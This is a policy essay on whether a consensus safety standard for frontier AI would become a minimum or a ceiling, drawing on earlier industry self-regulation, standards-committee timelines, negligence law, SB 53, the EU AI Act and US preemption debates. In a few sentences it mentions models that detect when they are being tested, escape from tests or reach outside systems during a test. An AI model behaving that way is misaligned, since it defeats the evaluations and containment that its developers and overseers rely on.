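| Responsible Care to 2001 | No | Toxic emissions | No better, possibly worse |
| Responsible Care to 2001 | No | Accidents | Fewer, by an uncertain amount |
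| Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes | Toxic emissions | No detectable change |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes | Accidents | No detectable change |

Neither outside audits nor public data alone can explain this pattern. Adding audits to Responsible Care made no detectable difference, and members did no better than other firms even though American plants had reported their toxic emissions to a government register since 1987. The raw figures were hard to compare, so researchers had to do a good deal of statistical work to adjust for each plant's size, products and chemicals before they could discover that the programme was not reducing pollution. King and Lenox argue that membership can even act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike.

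The results fit better with the idea that firms do more to prevent failures that hurt the firm itself. Certified firms and programme members did better on injuries, accidents and legal violations, all of which can cost a company money, than on emissions that mainly harm other people. Six results from three programmes are not enough to establish this, and the lower pollution that Prakash and Potoski found among ISO 14001 firms does not fit it well.

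Penalties could make companies bear more of the cost. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. The scholar Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute, which twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. In one case, the commission ordered a shutdown. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, draws on King's research and likewise concludes that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

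The nuclear institute also had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. Frontier AI has even fewer companies, but they compete intensely, and no regulator with the power to close a laboratory backs the White House accord.

### ISO 9000 and the kind of innovation

Critics who fear that a standard would freeze safety practice can point to research on ISO 9000, the family of quality-management standards. *Process management and technological innovation* (Benner and Tushman, 2002) compared 20 years of patents and ISO 9000 certifications in the paint and photography industries. Firms with more process management, which means documenting routines and making them more consistent, produced more innovations that built on their existing knowledge. A smaller share of their innovations explored something new.

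This is better evidence of a shift in effort than of freezing. Suppose a firm goes from ten incremental and ten exploratory patents to twenty incremental and ten exploratory. Its exploratory share falls from a half to a third, although it is exploring as much as before. Firms may also seek ISO 9000 certification when their technology is mature, in which case they might have turned to incremental work anyway.

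The shift can still harm a firm. *Dynamic or static capabilities?* describes how ISO 9000 spread through the photography industry in the 1990s while digital technology was replacing film. A company that concentrated on making better film would have been improving a product with little future. *Exploitation, exploration, and process management* (Benner and Tushman, 2003) argues that process management benefits organisations in stable conditions but is inconsistent with anything beyond incremental change.

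Frontier AI is far from stable. A certified testing process might lead a developer to run its existing hacking tests more reliably, which would be an improvement. But it might also take staff away from designing tests for models that can tell when someone is testing them. A standard could reduce that risk by counting research on new safety methods towards compliance, and by letting a developer replace a documented test as soon as it has a better one.

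### What an AI certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. An organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society. It then decides how much risk to accept and chooses controls to deal with the risks it has identified. It must explain why it left out any control on the standard's list, and it must carry out internal audits.

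Amazon and Anthropic were among the first frontier developers to obtain certificates. Amazon announced one covering four of its cloud services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. A certificate's scope matters, as it did under the old payment-card standard, because a certificate for a public product need not cover internal models.

A certificate also does not show that a model is below a threshold for helping with biological weapons, that its safeguards would withstand expert attack, or that the developer would stop work if they failed. A developer can include these dangers in its risk assessment, and an auditor would then check whether the developer followed its own procedures for them.

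Certification might still fill some gaps in the companies' safety frameworks. Most do not mention an internal audit of AI safety, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits of whatever falls within the certificate's scope. Judging by the OHSAS 18001 results, these routine checks could reduce familiar failures, such as a model reaching outside systems during a test. We can infer much less from those results about dangers that a developer has never encountered.

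Researchers could not easily repeat the injury and pollution studies for ISO/IEC 42001, because there are too few frontier developers and AI has nothing like the register of toxic emissions. Reputation may also be a weak incentive in such a small industry. Potoski and Prakash note that a certificate does little to distinguish a company once all its competitors have one.

A frontier standard could use ISO/IEC 42001 as a base and add results that outsiders can compare. Besides reporting to a shared register any escapes from tests, each developer might have to publish how long its safeguards lasted against a shared team of attackers and how quickly it fixed the faults they found. The standard would have to cover internal models. Auditors could then verify results as well as procedures, and a regulator or large customer would have specific grounds to act if the results were bad.

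## How quickly a standard is corrected or tightened

A developer can replace one of its own tests in an afternoon, but a standards committee has to consult its members and hold a vote first. Critics who say that a standard would freeze safety practice are partly making a claim about this delay. Anyone can check that claim against the committees' rules and the history of older standards.

### What the rules allow

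New joint rules came into force at ISO and IEC on 5 October 2026 (ISO/IEC 2026). National members first vote for 12 weeks on whether to start a standard, or eight if the committee's chair shortens the ballot. A working group then writes a draft. Members comment on it for at least eight weeks, vote on a revised draft for 12 weeks, and vote on the final text for six. The ballots and comment periods alone take 38 weeks, and the rules allow up to 54 more for steps such as compiling comments and preparing the final text.

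ISO's head office cancels a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though a standard can get one extension of up to a year. ISO (2026) told its committees that this deadline replaces the earlier choice of development tracks, which Roberts and Ziosi put at 18, 24 or 36 months.

A committee can skip some steps to revise a standard faster. A revision doesn't need the opening ballot, the chair can drop the comment round, and the final vote is unnecessary if the draft passes without technical changes. A simple revision could therefore need only one 12-week vote. Committees can also choose a kind of document that takes less time to produce.

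| Document | When a committee uses it | Approval | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Members can agree on a full standard | Votes of 12 and six weeks, with two-thirds in favour | No limit, if the committee keeps confirming it |
| Technical Specification | The subject is still developing | One eight-week vote, with two-thirds in favour | No limit, if the committee keeps confirming it |
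| Publicly Available Specification | There is an urgent need | One eight-week vote, with a simple majority | Six years at most |

All three can contain requirements. A committee can also adopt a specification that an outside organisation has already published, so a frontier AI text could become an international document within months if the committee's members wanted that.

Even so, a fixed test can become useless before a committee finishes writing it into a standard. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Under the new 36-month limit, a committee that began work on the day of the launch would have until July 2028 to reach its final vote. A test of hacking ability could become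 useless just as quickly, although skill at mathematics is not itself a measure of danger.

ISO and IEC rules seldom require a committee to revisit a published standard. ISO has reviewed its standards every five years and IEC every three to 12, according to Ziosi and colleagues. From May 2027, both will use a "stability date", the year until which the committee expects the text to stay the same. The first date can be up to five years after publication. The committee must then confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard, and each confirmation can last up to 12 years. A standard published in 2027 could therefore stay unchanged until 2044 with only one review, in 2032.

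The committee could also choose a much earlier date, and it can start on a second edition before the first has come out. But it has to use the full procedure for any substantive change. ISO/IEC allow quick corrections only for errors and ambiguities, and expressly not for outdated information. ANSI's rules, which govern the American project, also call for a review within five years. As an alternative, they allow continuous maintenance, in which anyone can propose a change at any time and the committee considers it on a published schedule.

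### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and leaves much of the detail to standards. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one that August.

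In *What happened*, adamleonsmith gives several reasons: the complexity of the work, limited resources, legal requirements that existing international work did not cover, and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, it could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves time, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

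The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes, the Commission still had to check that the standard matched the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission listed it in October, 41 months after the original request, when the other standards were still unfinished.

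By then the EU had postponed parts of the law itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time, though Raposo's main complaint is that the Act requires too much.

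In Europe, the lack of a standard harmed safety practice by giving companies at least an extra year before their legal duties applied. Critics of an early standard expect a different harm, which is that a weak standard would keep practice from improving.

Frontier developers face a longer wait. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would take effect in mid-2030. Until then, the Commission points developers to its Code of Practice, although only a harmonised standard brings a presumption that developers who follow it comply with the law.

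Independent experts wrote the code in under a year, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Act tells the Commission's AI Office to encourage reviews of such codes, particularly as standards emerge. The Commission expects to review this one at least every two years, so the first review would be due by summer 2027. European Parliament Research reports the 2026 amendments to the Act but no revision of the code. The code also requires signatories to reassess their own safety frameworks at least once a year.

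### A rule that outlived its reasons

For decades, many organisations made their staff change passwords every few months. In 1985 the US Department of Defense's *Password Management Guideline* recommended a maximum lifetime of one year and gave a formula:

*chance of a correct guess = password lifetime × guessing rate ÷ number of possible passwords*.

An attacker who makes ten guesses a minute for a year against a password of eight random lower-case letters has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of success, and halving the password's lifetime halves that chance. But an attacker who steals a file of scrambled passwords can guess on a separate computer. At a billion guesses a second, trying all 209 billion combinations takes about three and a half minutes, so changing the password every 90 days hardly helps.

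Regular changes could still lock out someone who had learned a password, provided the user picked an unrelated new one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using more than 7,700 old accounts from a university that had required a change every three months. Given a user's earlier password, their software could break into 17% of the accounts in fewer than five guesses. With a stolen password file, it found 41% of the new passwords within about three seconds each. Many users had only changed a number or swapped a letter for a symbol.

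Official advice took years to change. Britain's government security advisers advised against routine password changes in 2015. In June 2017 NIST said that organisations should not require password changes unless there was evidence that someone else had obtained the password, and in 2025 it strengthened "should not" to "shall not".

Standards based on the old advice took even longer to change. NIST's own catalogue of security controls called for a maximum password lifetime until its September 2020 edition. The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, required a new password every 90 days. Version 4.0 added an alternative to this rule in March 2022, but the old version remained valid until March 2024, nearly seven years after NIST's reversal and about 14 years after the study. The version of the electric-grid standard that Stevens and colleagues audited requires a password change at least every 15 months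 where a password is the only protection.

Separate committees and timetables for each standard are a more likely explanation for this delay than self-interested opposition, since users disliked the rule and few companies profited from it. Security managers also had a reason to be cautious, because they could expect blame if they dropped a familiar protection and a breach followed. A frontier AI standard could face similar delays if insurers, government buyers and other standards bodies copied its tests into their own documents, as the IRS did with NIST's old catalogue.

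### A rule that became stricter

Web certificates show that an industry standard can also tighten a great deal. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real website, for example. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates for a limited time. A thief who steals the site's secret key may be able to impersonate the site until its certificate expires, because browsers don't reliably detect when an authority cancels one early.

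The CA/Browser Forum, whose members are mainly certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime of a certificate. A change needs the support of two-thirds of the authorities that vote and more than half of the browser makers.

| In effect from | Maximum lifetime | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months | The Forum's first shared requirements |
| April 2015 | 39 months | The same requirements |
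| March 2018 | 825 days | A 2017 vote |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple's own limit, which the Forum then adopted |
| March 2026 | 200 days | A 2025 vote |
| March 2027 | 100 days | The same vote |
| March 2029 | 47 days | The same vote |

In September 2019 Google proposed cutting the limit on certificate lifetimes from 825 days to 398. All seven browser-side members who voted supported it, but the certificate authorities voted against it by 20 to 11. Many of their customers objected to the extra work of replacing certificates more often.

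Apple went ahead anyway, announcing in February 2020 that its devices would reject certificates issued on or after 1 September if they lasted more than 398 days. The Forum's rules still allowed longer ones, but few customers would buy a certificate that didn't work on an iPhone. The Forum adopted Apple's limit that July.

In April 2025 the Forum approved Apple's proposal to reach 47 days by 2029. Twenty-five authorities voted for it, five abstained and none voted against. Software that renews certificates automatically had become common by then, which made short lifetimes much more practical. The authorities also knew that a browser maker could act without them. The vote doesn't show which of these mattered more. The shorter limit makes a large difference to security. A key stolen at a random point in a certificate's life stays useful to the thief for an average of 412 days under the 825-day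 limit and about 24 days under the 47-day limit.

### Who could go beyond the committee

Apple decided which certificates its devices would accept, and websites needed the visitors who used those devices. The devices could check a certificate's lifetime instantly, and certificate authorities and their customers bore most of the cost. NIST had no comparable power over the private bodies that had followed its old advice on passwords.

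For frontier AI, suppliers of computing power have the widest reach, because developers need chips even for models they use only internally. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the largest cloud services and also develop AI models, so they would be judging themselves and their competitors. Nvidia supplies much of the industry, but it would lose revenue whenever it refused a customer.

A government could refuse to buy models that met only the agreed minimum. This would work if its contracts were valuable enough, though it would have to go without some capable products. The EU has a stronger position because its AI Office can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models and seek restrictions on a model's sale across the EU. But the office must act within the law, and developers can challenge it in court, so it could not announce a new limit as freely as Apple did.

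A gatekeeper would also need a requirement as easy to check as an expiry date. It could ask for proof that an independent team had tested the current version of a model in the past six months, which would be easier to verify than whether the model was safe. Once enough testers were available, it could shorten the period to three months.

Gatekeepers can make mistakes too. Apple overrode most of the authorities, and they would have had little recourse if its limit had been a bad one.

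### Building change into the text

If no gatekeeper comes forward, the drafters can still write the standard so that it changes more easily.

A standard could require "state-of-the-art" methods, as the EU code does for model evaluations. The requirement would then become stricter as methods improve, without another vote. But it may do little if developers decide what counts as state of the art, and it could weaken if they all cut back together. The EU's 2026 amendment, which bans certain AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, partly addresses this problem. Its preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A developer would still have to meet the second condition even if the whole industry cut back.

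Graded levels would let a committee add a stricter grade without reopening the lower ones. The EU's energy labels ran from A to G, but as appliances improved, officials added A+, A++ and A+++. By 2014, A+ still sounded excellent but was the lowest grade that most new refrigerators could legally have. The EU returned to an A-to-G scale in 2021 and set the top grade so high that hardly any product reached it. Its law calls for a review of the scale when about 30% of products sold reach the top grade. A frontier AI standard could use a similar trigger, but there are only about a dozen developers, so one company's decision could determine whether the review took place.

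An expiry date forces a committee to revisit its standard, but anyone who would prefer no standard can stall until it lapses. It would be safer to keep the standard in force and stop auditors from renewing certificates when the tests are out of date. Developers that valued their certificates would then have a reason to help agree on new tests. They might also press the committee to approve poor tests quickly, so someone other than the developers should have to sign off on them.

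Requirements with future start dates, like those in the 47-day schedule, give companies time to prepare. Since the levels are fixed in advance, a developer has no reason to hide its best work to keep the next requirement low. But drafters have to guess several years ahead what will be adequate, and they may postpone the change when the date arrives. The EU's high-risk rules were especially easy to postpone because they relied on standards that did not yet exist. A start date is more believable if companies already have everything they need to comply.

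Tests that wear out within a year are probably best handled by a version of the split that Roberts and Ziosi recommend, with lasting duties in a stable core and current tests in an annex that a small group can change quickly. ISO/IEC already allow something similar, since a committee can ask for a "maintenance agency" when a document will need frequent changes. The group would also need a rule for when to act. Ziosi and colleagues recommend setting clear criteria for updating a risk management system, and a committee could do the same for tests. For example, once any model scored 80% on a test, the group might have 90 days to replace it.

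The annex would contain the details that matter most to developers, and fewer people would examine each change. Roberts and Ziosi warn that faster procedures at standards bodies risk corporate capture for this reason. As a safeguard, the group could be allowed to tighten a test immediately but required to hold a full ballot to loosen one. The password rule shows the danger in that, because dropping compulsory password changes would have looked like loosening even though the evidence supported it. The group would therefore need the power to remove a test that didn't work, provided it published its evidence and independent specialists agreed.

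## Whether the law treats a standard as a minimum or as a defence

Even a committee that keeps its standard up to date may have no control over how courts and regulators use it. A court applying ordinary negligence law can find that a developer should have done more than the standard required, but if the law provides a safe harbour, following the standard can defeat the claim.

### Industry custom and negligence

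In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug companies supplied one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled that this common practice was no excuse. A whole industry can lag behind, he wrote, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

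A consensus standard drafted from today's frameworks would put industry custom in writing. A court would probably treat compliance as evidence, but not proof, that a developer had been careful. American courts generally treat compliance with government safety rules the same way, so someone who follows a rule can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Breaking such a rule without an excuse, however, often counts as negligence in itself.

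Hand later gave a formula for deciding which further precautions a court should expect. In a 1947 case about another barge, he wrote that a party is careless if it omits a precaution for which

*burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm*.

Suppose a developer meets every clause of a standard and still has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. An extra safeguard costing $5 million would halve that chance, reducing the expected damage by $10 million. On Hand's test, the developer should install it even though the standard doesn't require it.

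Medicine is the main exception. In many American states, courts largely define careful treatment by what doctors customarily do, so a doctor who followed customary practice has a strong defence. If judges came to see AI safety as a similar specialist matter, an industry standard would come much closer to being the most the law requires.

Negligence law also gives developers only a weak incentive to prevent the very largest harms. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so a developer with $50 billion in assets would bear only a tenth of a $500 billion loss. The victims would also have to show that the missing precaution caused their injuries. If a criminal had misused the model, the victims might first have to persuade the court that the developer had a duty to protect them from that criminal.

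### Laws that turn a standard into a defence

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against negligence claims after a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The legislature stated that it did not intend to create a minimum standard, so a company that ignores every framework does not violate the Act, but it cannot use this defence if someone sues.

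In the example above, such a defence would remove the legal reason to spend the extra $5 million, because the developer would already be safe from the claim.

Ohio's law does put some pressure on businesses to keep up, because they lose the defence if they don't conform to a revised framework within a year of its publication. That works only if the framework's owner revises it. Connecticut chose a weaker reward in 2021. Its law protects companies that follow a named framework from punitive damages but leaves them liable for victims' actual losses from a breach, so they keep some reason to go beyond the framework.

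A few AI laws have similar clauses. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as building a system intended to encourage self-harm, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk framework. In 2024, Colorado's legislature included a comparable defence, based on NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, in a law about discrimination by automated decisions.

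Neither clause would protect a frontier developer from a lawsuit by the victims of a catastrophe. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have come much closer by offering developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their model. Such a law would give the drafters of a standard considerable power over what victims could recover, and give developers a strong reason to keep the standard modest.

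The case for a safe harbour is that it gets companies to adopt a standard they would otherwise ignore, as nearly all British firms ignored Cyber Essentials. This benefit matters less for frontier AI, where regulators have only about a dozen companies to reach and can impose duties on them directly.

### How a standard enters SB 53

California's frontier AI law has no safe harbour of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

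The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, one of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This clause would cover any American National Standard that the INCITS project produces and any future ISO/IEC standard on frontier AI.

The clause requires developers to describe how they use standards but not to adopt any, so how strictly a standard binds a developer could depend on what the developer writes in its framework. Suppose it writes, "We meet every requirement of the 2027 standard." Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If it instead writes, "We consider relevant standards when we update our procedures," the attorney general would have very little to enforce.

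Whether the duty rises would also depend on small choices of wording. It would tighten whenever the committee revised the text if the developer had promised to follow "the current edition", but not if it had promised to follow the 2027 edition. A developer can drop either promise by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and no official has to accept the justification.

Complying with SB 53 does not protect a developer from other claims. The law's duties add to those under other law, and it leaves existing legal remedies in place. A court could still find that a developer was negligent even if the developer had published a framework and followed it faithfully.

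The law's arrangement for incident reports is more careful. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. The office must withdraw its acceptance if they stop being so. A developer that chooses to follow the federal requirements instead and then breaks them also breaks California's law.

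This would be a good model for recognising a safety standard because it saves companies duplicate work without letting a weaker text replace a stronger one. But it covers only incident reporting and only federal documents, so an INCITS standard would not qualify unless a federal agency adopted its reporting requirements.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should go further than SB 53. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wanted agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and require companies to follow the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. It preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature had passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

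New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped the ban on release but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's law also requires outside audits. A consensus standard would be more useful to an auditor there than it is to California's attorney general, because it would supply criteria for the audit.

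### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act itself sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so a developer cannot reduce those duties by promising less. It must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep its models secure. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

At present, a developer can use the Code of Practice to show that it meets these duties, or it can decline to sign and show compliance in another way. Signing does not guarantee that the Commission will find the developer compliant, but the Commission can take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

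A harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity, so regulators would treat a developer that followed it as complying with the law unless they could show otherwise. The presumption applies only to the duties the standard covers. If a standard covered cyberattacks thoroughly but left out loss of control, a developer would still have to show separately how it managed that risk.

This puts a European standard somewhere between a minimum and a defence. A regulator can still ask for more, but has to prove that the standard was not enough. The Commission can also refuse to list a weak standard in the Official Journal, or remove an outdated one. Delays have left general-purpose models without a harmonised standard, so nobody yet knows how readily the Commission would use these powers on a standard for those models.

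The presumption also does little to stop lawsuits. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts presume that a product was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm. The directive has no matching presumption in favour of a product that met the requirements. An injured person could therefore use a breach against the developer more easily than the developer could use compliance as a defence.

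### Whether enforceable promises get smaller

SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, however ambitious the framework was. A company that promises two days of testing and carries out one has broken the law, while a company that promises and carries out half a day has not, although it tested its model less. Lawyers would probably advise either company to promise less.

Some courts have tried to avoid discouraging businesses from setting themselves demanding rules. In 2005 New York's highest court ruled that staff's failure to follow an in-house rule did not by itself make the Metropolitan Opera liable, because the rule required more than ordinary care. If breaking such a rule were enough for liability, businesses would be legally safer without one.

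The fines alone are unlikely to worry a large developer. The maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. A large developer would probably worry more about bad publicity and about a proven violation being used against it in a private lawsuit.

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document for legal compliance and kept their older policies as voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, aims to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. The company says its Preparedness Framework may go beyond those requirements.

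The legal document describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely resemble the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. But the legal document does not attach particular safeguards to each tier. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, whereas the legal document commits the company to "appropriate" measures and to withholding release if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which it does not quantify.

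The treatment of standards is similarly loose. OpenAI describes its approach to frontier risk as "informed by" standards such as ISO 42001 and NIST's AI framework, and an attorney general would struggle to prove that a standard had not informed a company's approach. For information security, where customers have long asked for certificates, the same document reports ISO 27001 certification and regular outside audits. If a new frontier standard became only another one that "informed" OpenAI's approach, SB 53 would add almost nothing to its force.

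In other respects the legal document is more demanding. It covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary policy a year earlier. It treats the result of a single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, which Collman and colleagues complained that companies failed to do. It also has no clause allowing weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model, though it may not need one, because it ties no specific safeguards to its tiers.

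Anthropic's two documents differ in a similar way. The thresholds in its voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a wider range of dangers for the compliance framework, including cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. The law seems to have broadened the list at both companies, because California and the EU specify dangers that developers must address.

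When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it said that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy. SB 53's duty to justify changes probably did not apply, because that policy was not Anthropic's framework under the law. Anthropic published its reasons anyway, apparently by choice.

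The voluntary policies are still partly subject to the law. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that claimed to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore face a penalty, though it could still change the policy at any time.

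These documents are good evidence that developers keep their legal promises separate from their wider ambitions, but weaker evidence that enforceability made those ambitions shrink. The vaguer wording that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found at Google DeepMind and xAI appeared before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI also has an ordinary reason to keep two documents, since the laws define catastrophic risk and covered models differently from its own policy. Before 2026 no such law bound either company to its framework, so even a modest enforceable document added a legal obligation.

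A legislature could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting the minimum contents of frameworks itself. If every framework had to link each threshold to named safeguards, a developer could not escape the duty by leaving them out. The Carnegie report on SB 53, by Ziosi and others, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the questions that California officials must settle as they carry out the law.

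### Whether Congress will let states ask for more

A federal standard could also prevent states and their courts from demanding more, even if Congress did not clearly intend it to. Whether it does can depend on the purpose of the rule. In the 1980s, federal regulators let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic protections. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit claiming that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag, because regulators had wanted a mix of devices on the road. The court did this even though, under the statute, meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law that judges develop through cases.

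In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal rule let carmakers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in certain rear seats. The court allowed a lawsuit over a lap belt because preserving that choice was not an important aim of the rule. A federal AI standard that let developers choose among several ways to test a model could lead to the same argument. If Congress wanted the standard to be a minimum, it would need to say whether the choice of methods was meant to protect developers from lawsuits.

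Congress has not yet agreed on a national rule. *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that an attempt to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill appeared to have failed in December 2025. On 11 December, President Trump then signed an executive order that, according to The Next Web (2026), created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

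In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that the block would apply to laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says these could include the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

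Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good. Buzbee has the same worry about federal rules that no state can correct.

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, promises a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting, to prevent a patchwork of state rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, welcomed the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

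Others want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal research group, called for "a strong federal floor" that preserved states' power to deal with new harms. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would accept preemption only if the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in its own proposal, and only for the specific functions that Congress took over, such as testing for catastrophic risk. It also wanted to keep state common-law claims, such as negligence.

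OpenAI has put more emphasis on building national rules from the state laws. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) describes an "emerging consensus" among those laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls the plan "reverse federalism", in which Congress would codify what California, New York and Illinois had already done. That would apply the state requirements nationwide, but whether they became a floor or a ceiling would depend on whether Congress let states add to them.

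The argument for a single rule is strongest for paperwork. Filling out a different incident form for each of three states takes developers time without making any model safer. But SB 53 already has a way to accept an equivalent federal report, so Congress could remove most of that duplication without stopping states from requiring better safeguards.

By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Supporters will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won control of both houses in November, which probably improves the chances of a stricter federal law. Preemption remains unsettled, since a Democrat co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act and President Trump, who wants to curb state AI laws, can veto any bill Congress passes.

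Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal experts at NIST to write enforceable standards instead and update them regularly. Her proposal, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would bar the release of any covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets those standards. Developers could not weaken this duty by writing a less ambitious framework. NIST could still borrow from a consensus standard, but reluctant companies could no longer block a stricter requirement by objecting in the standards committee.
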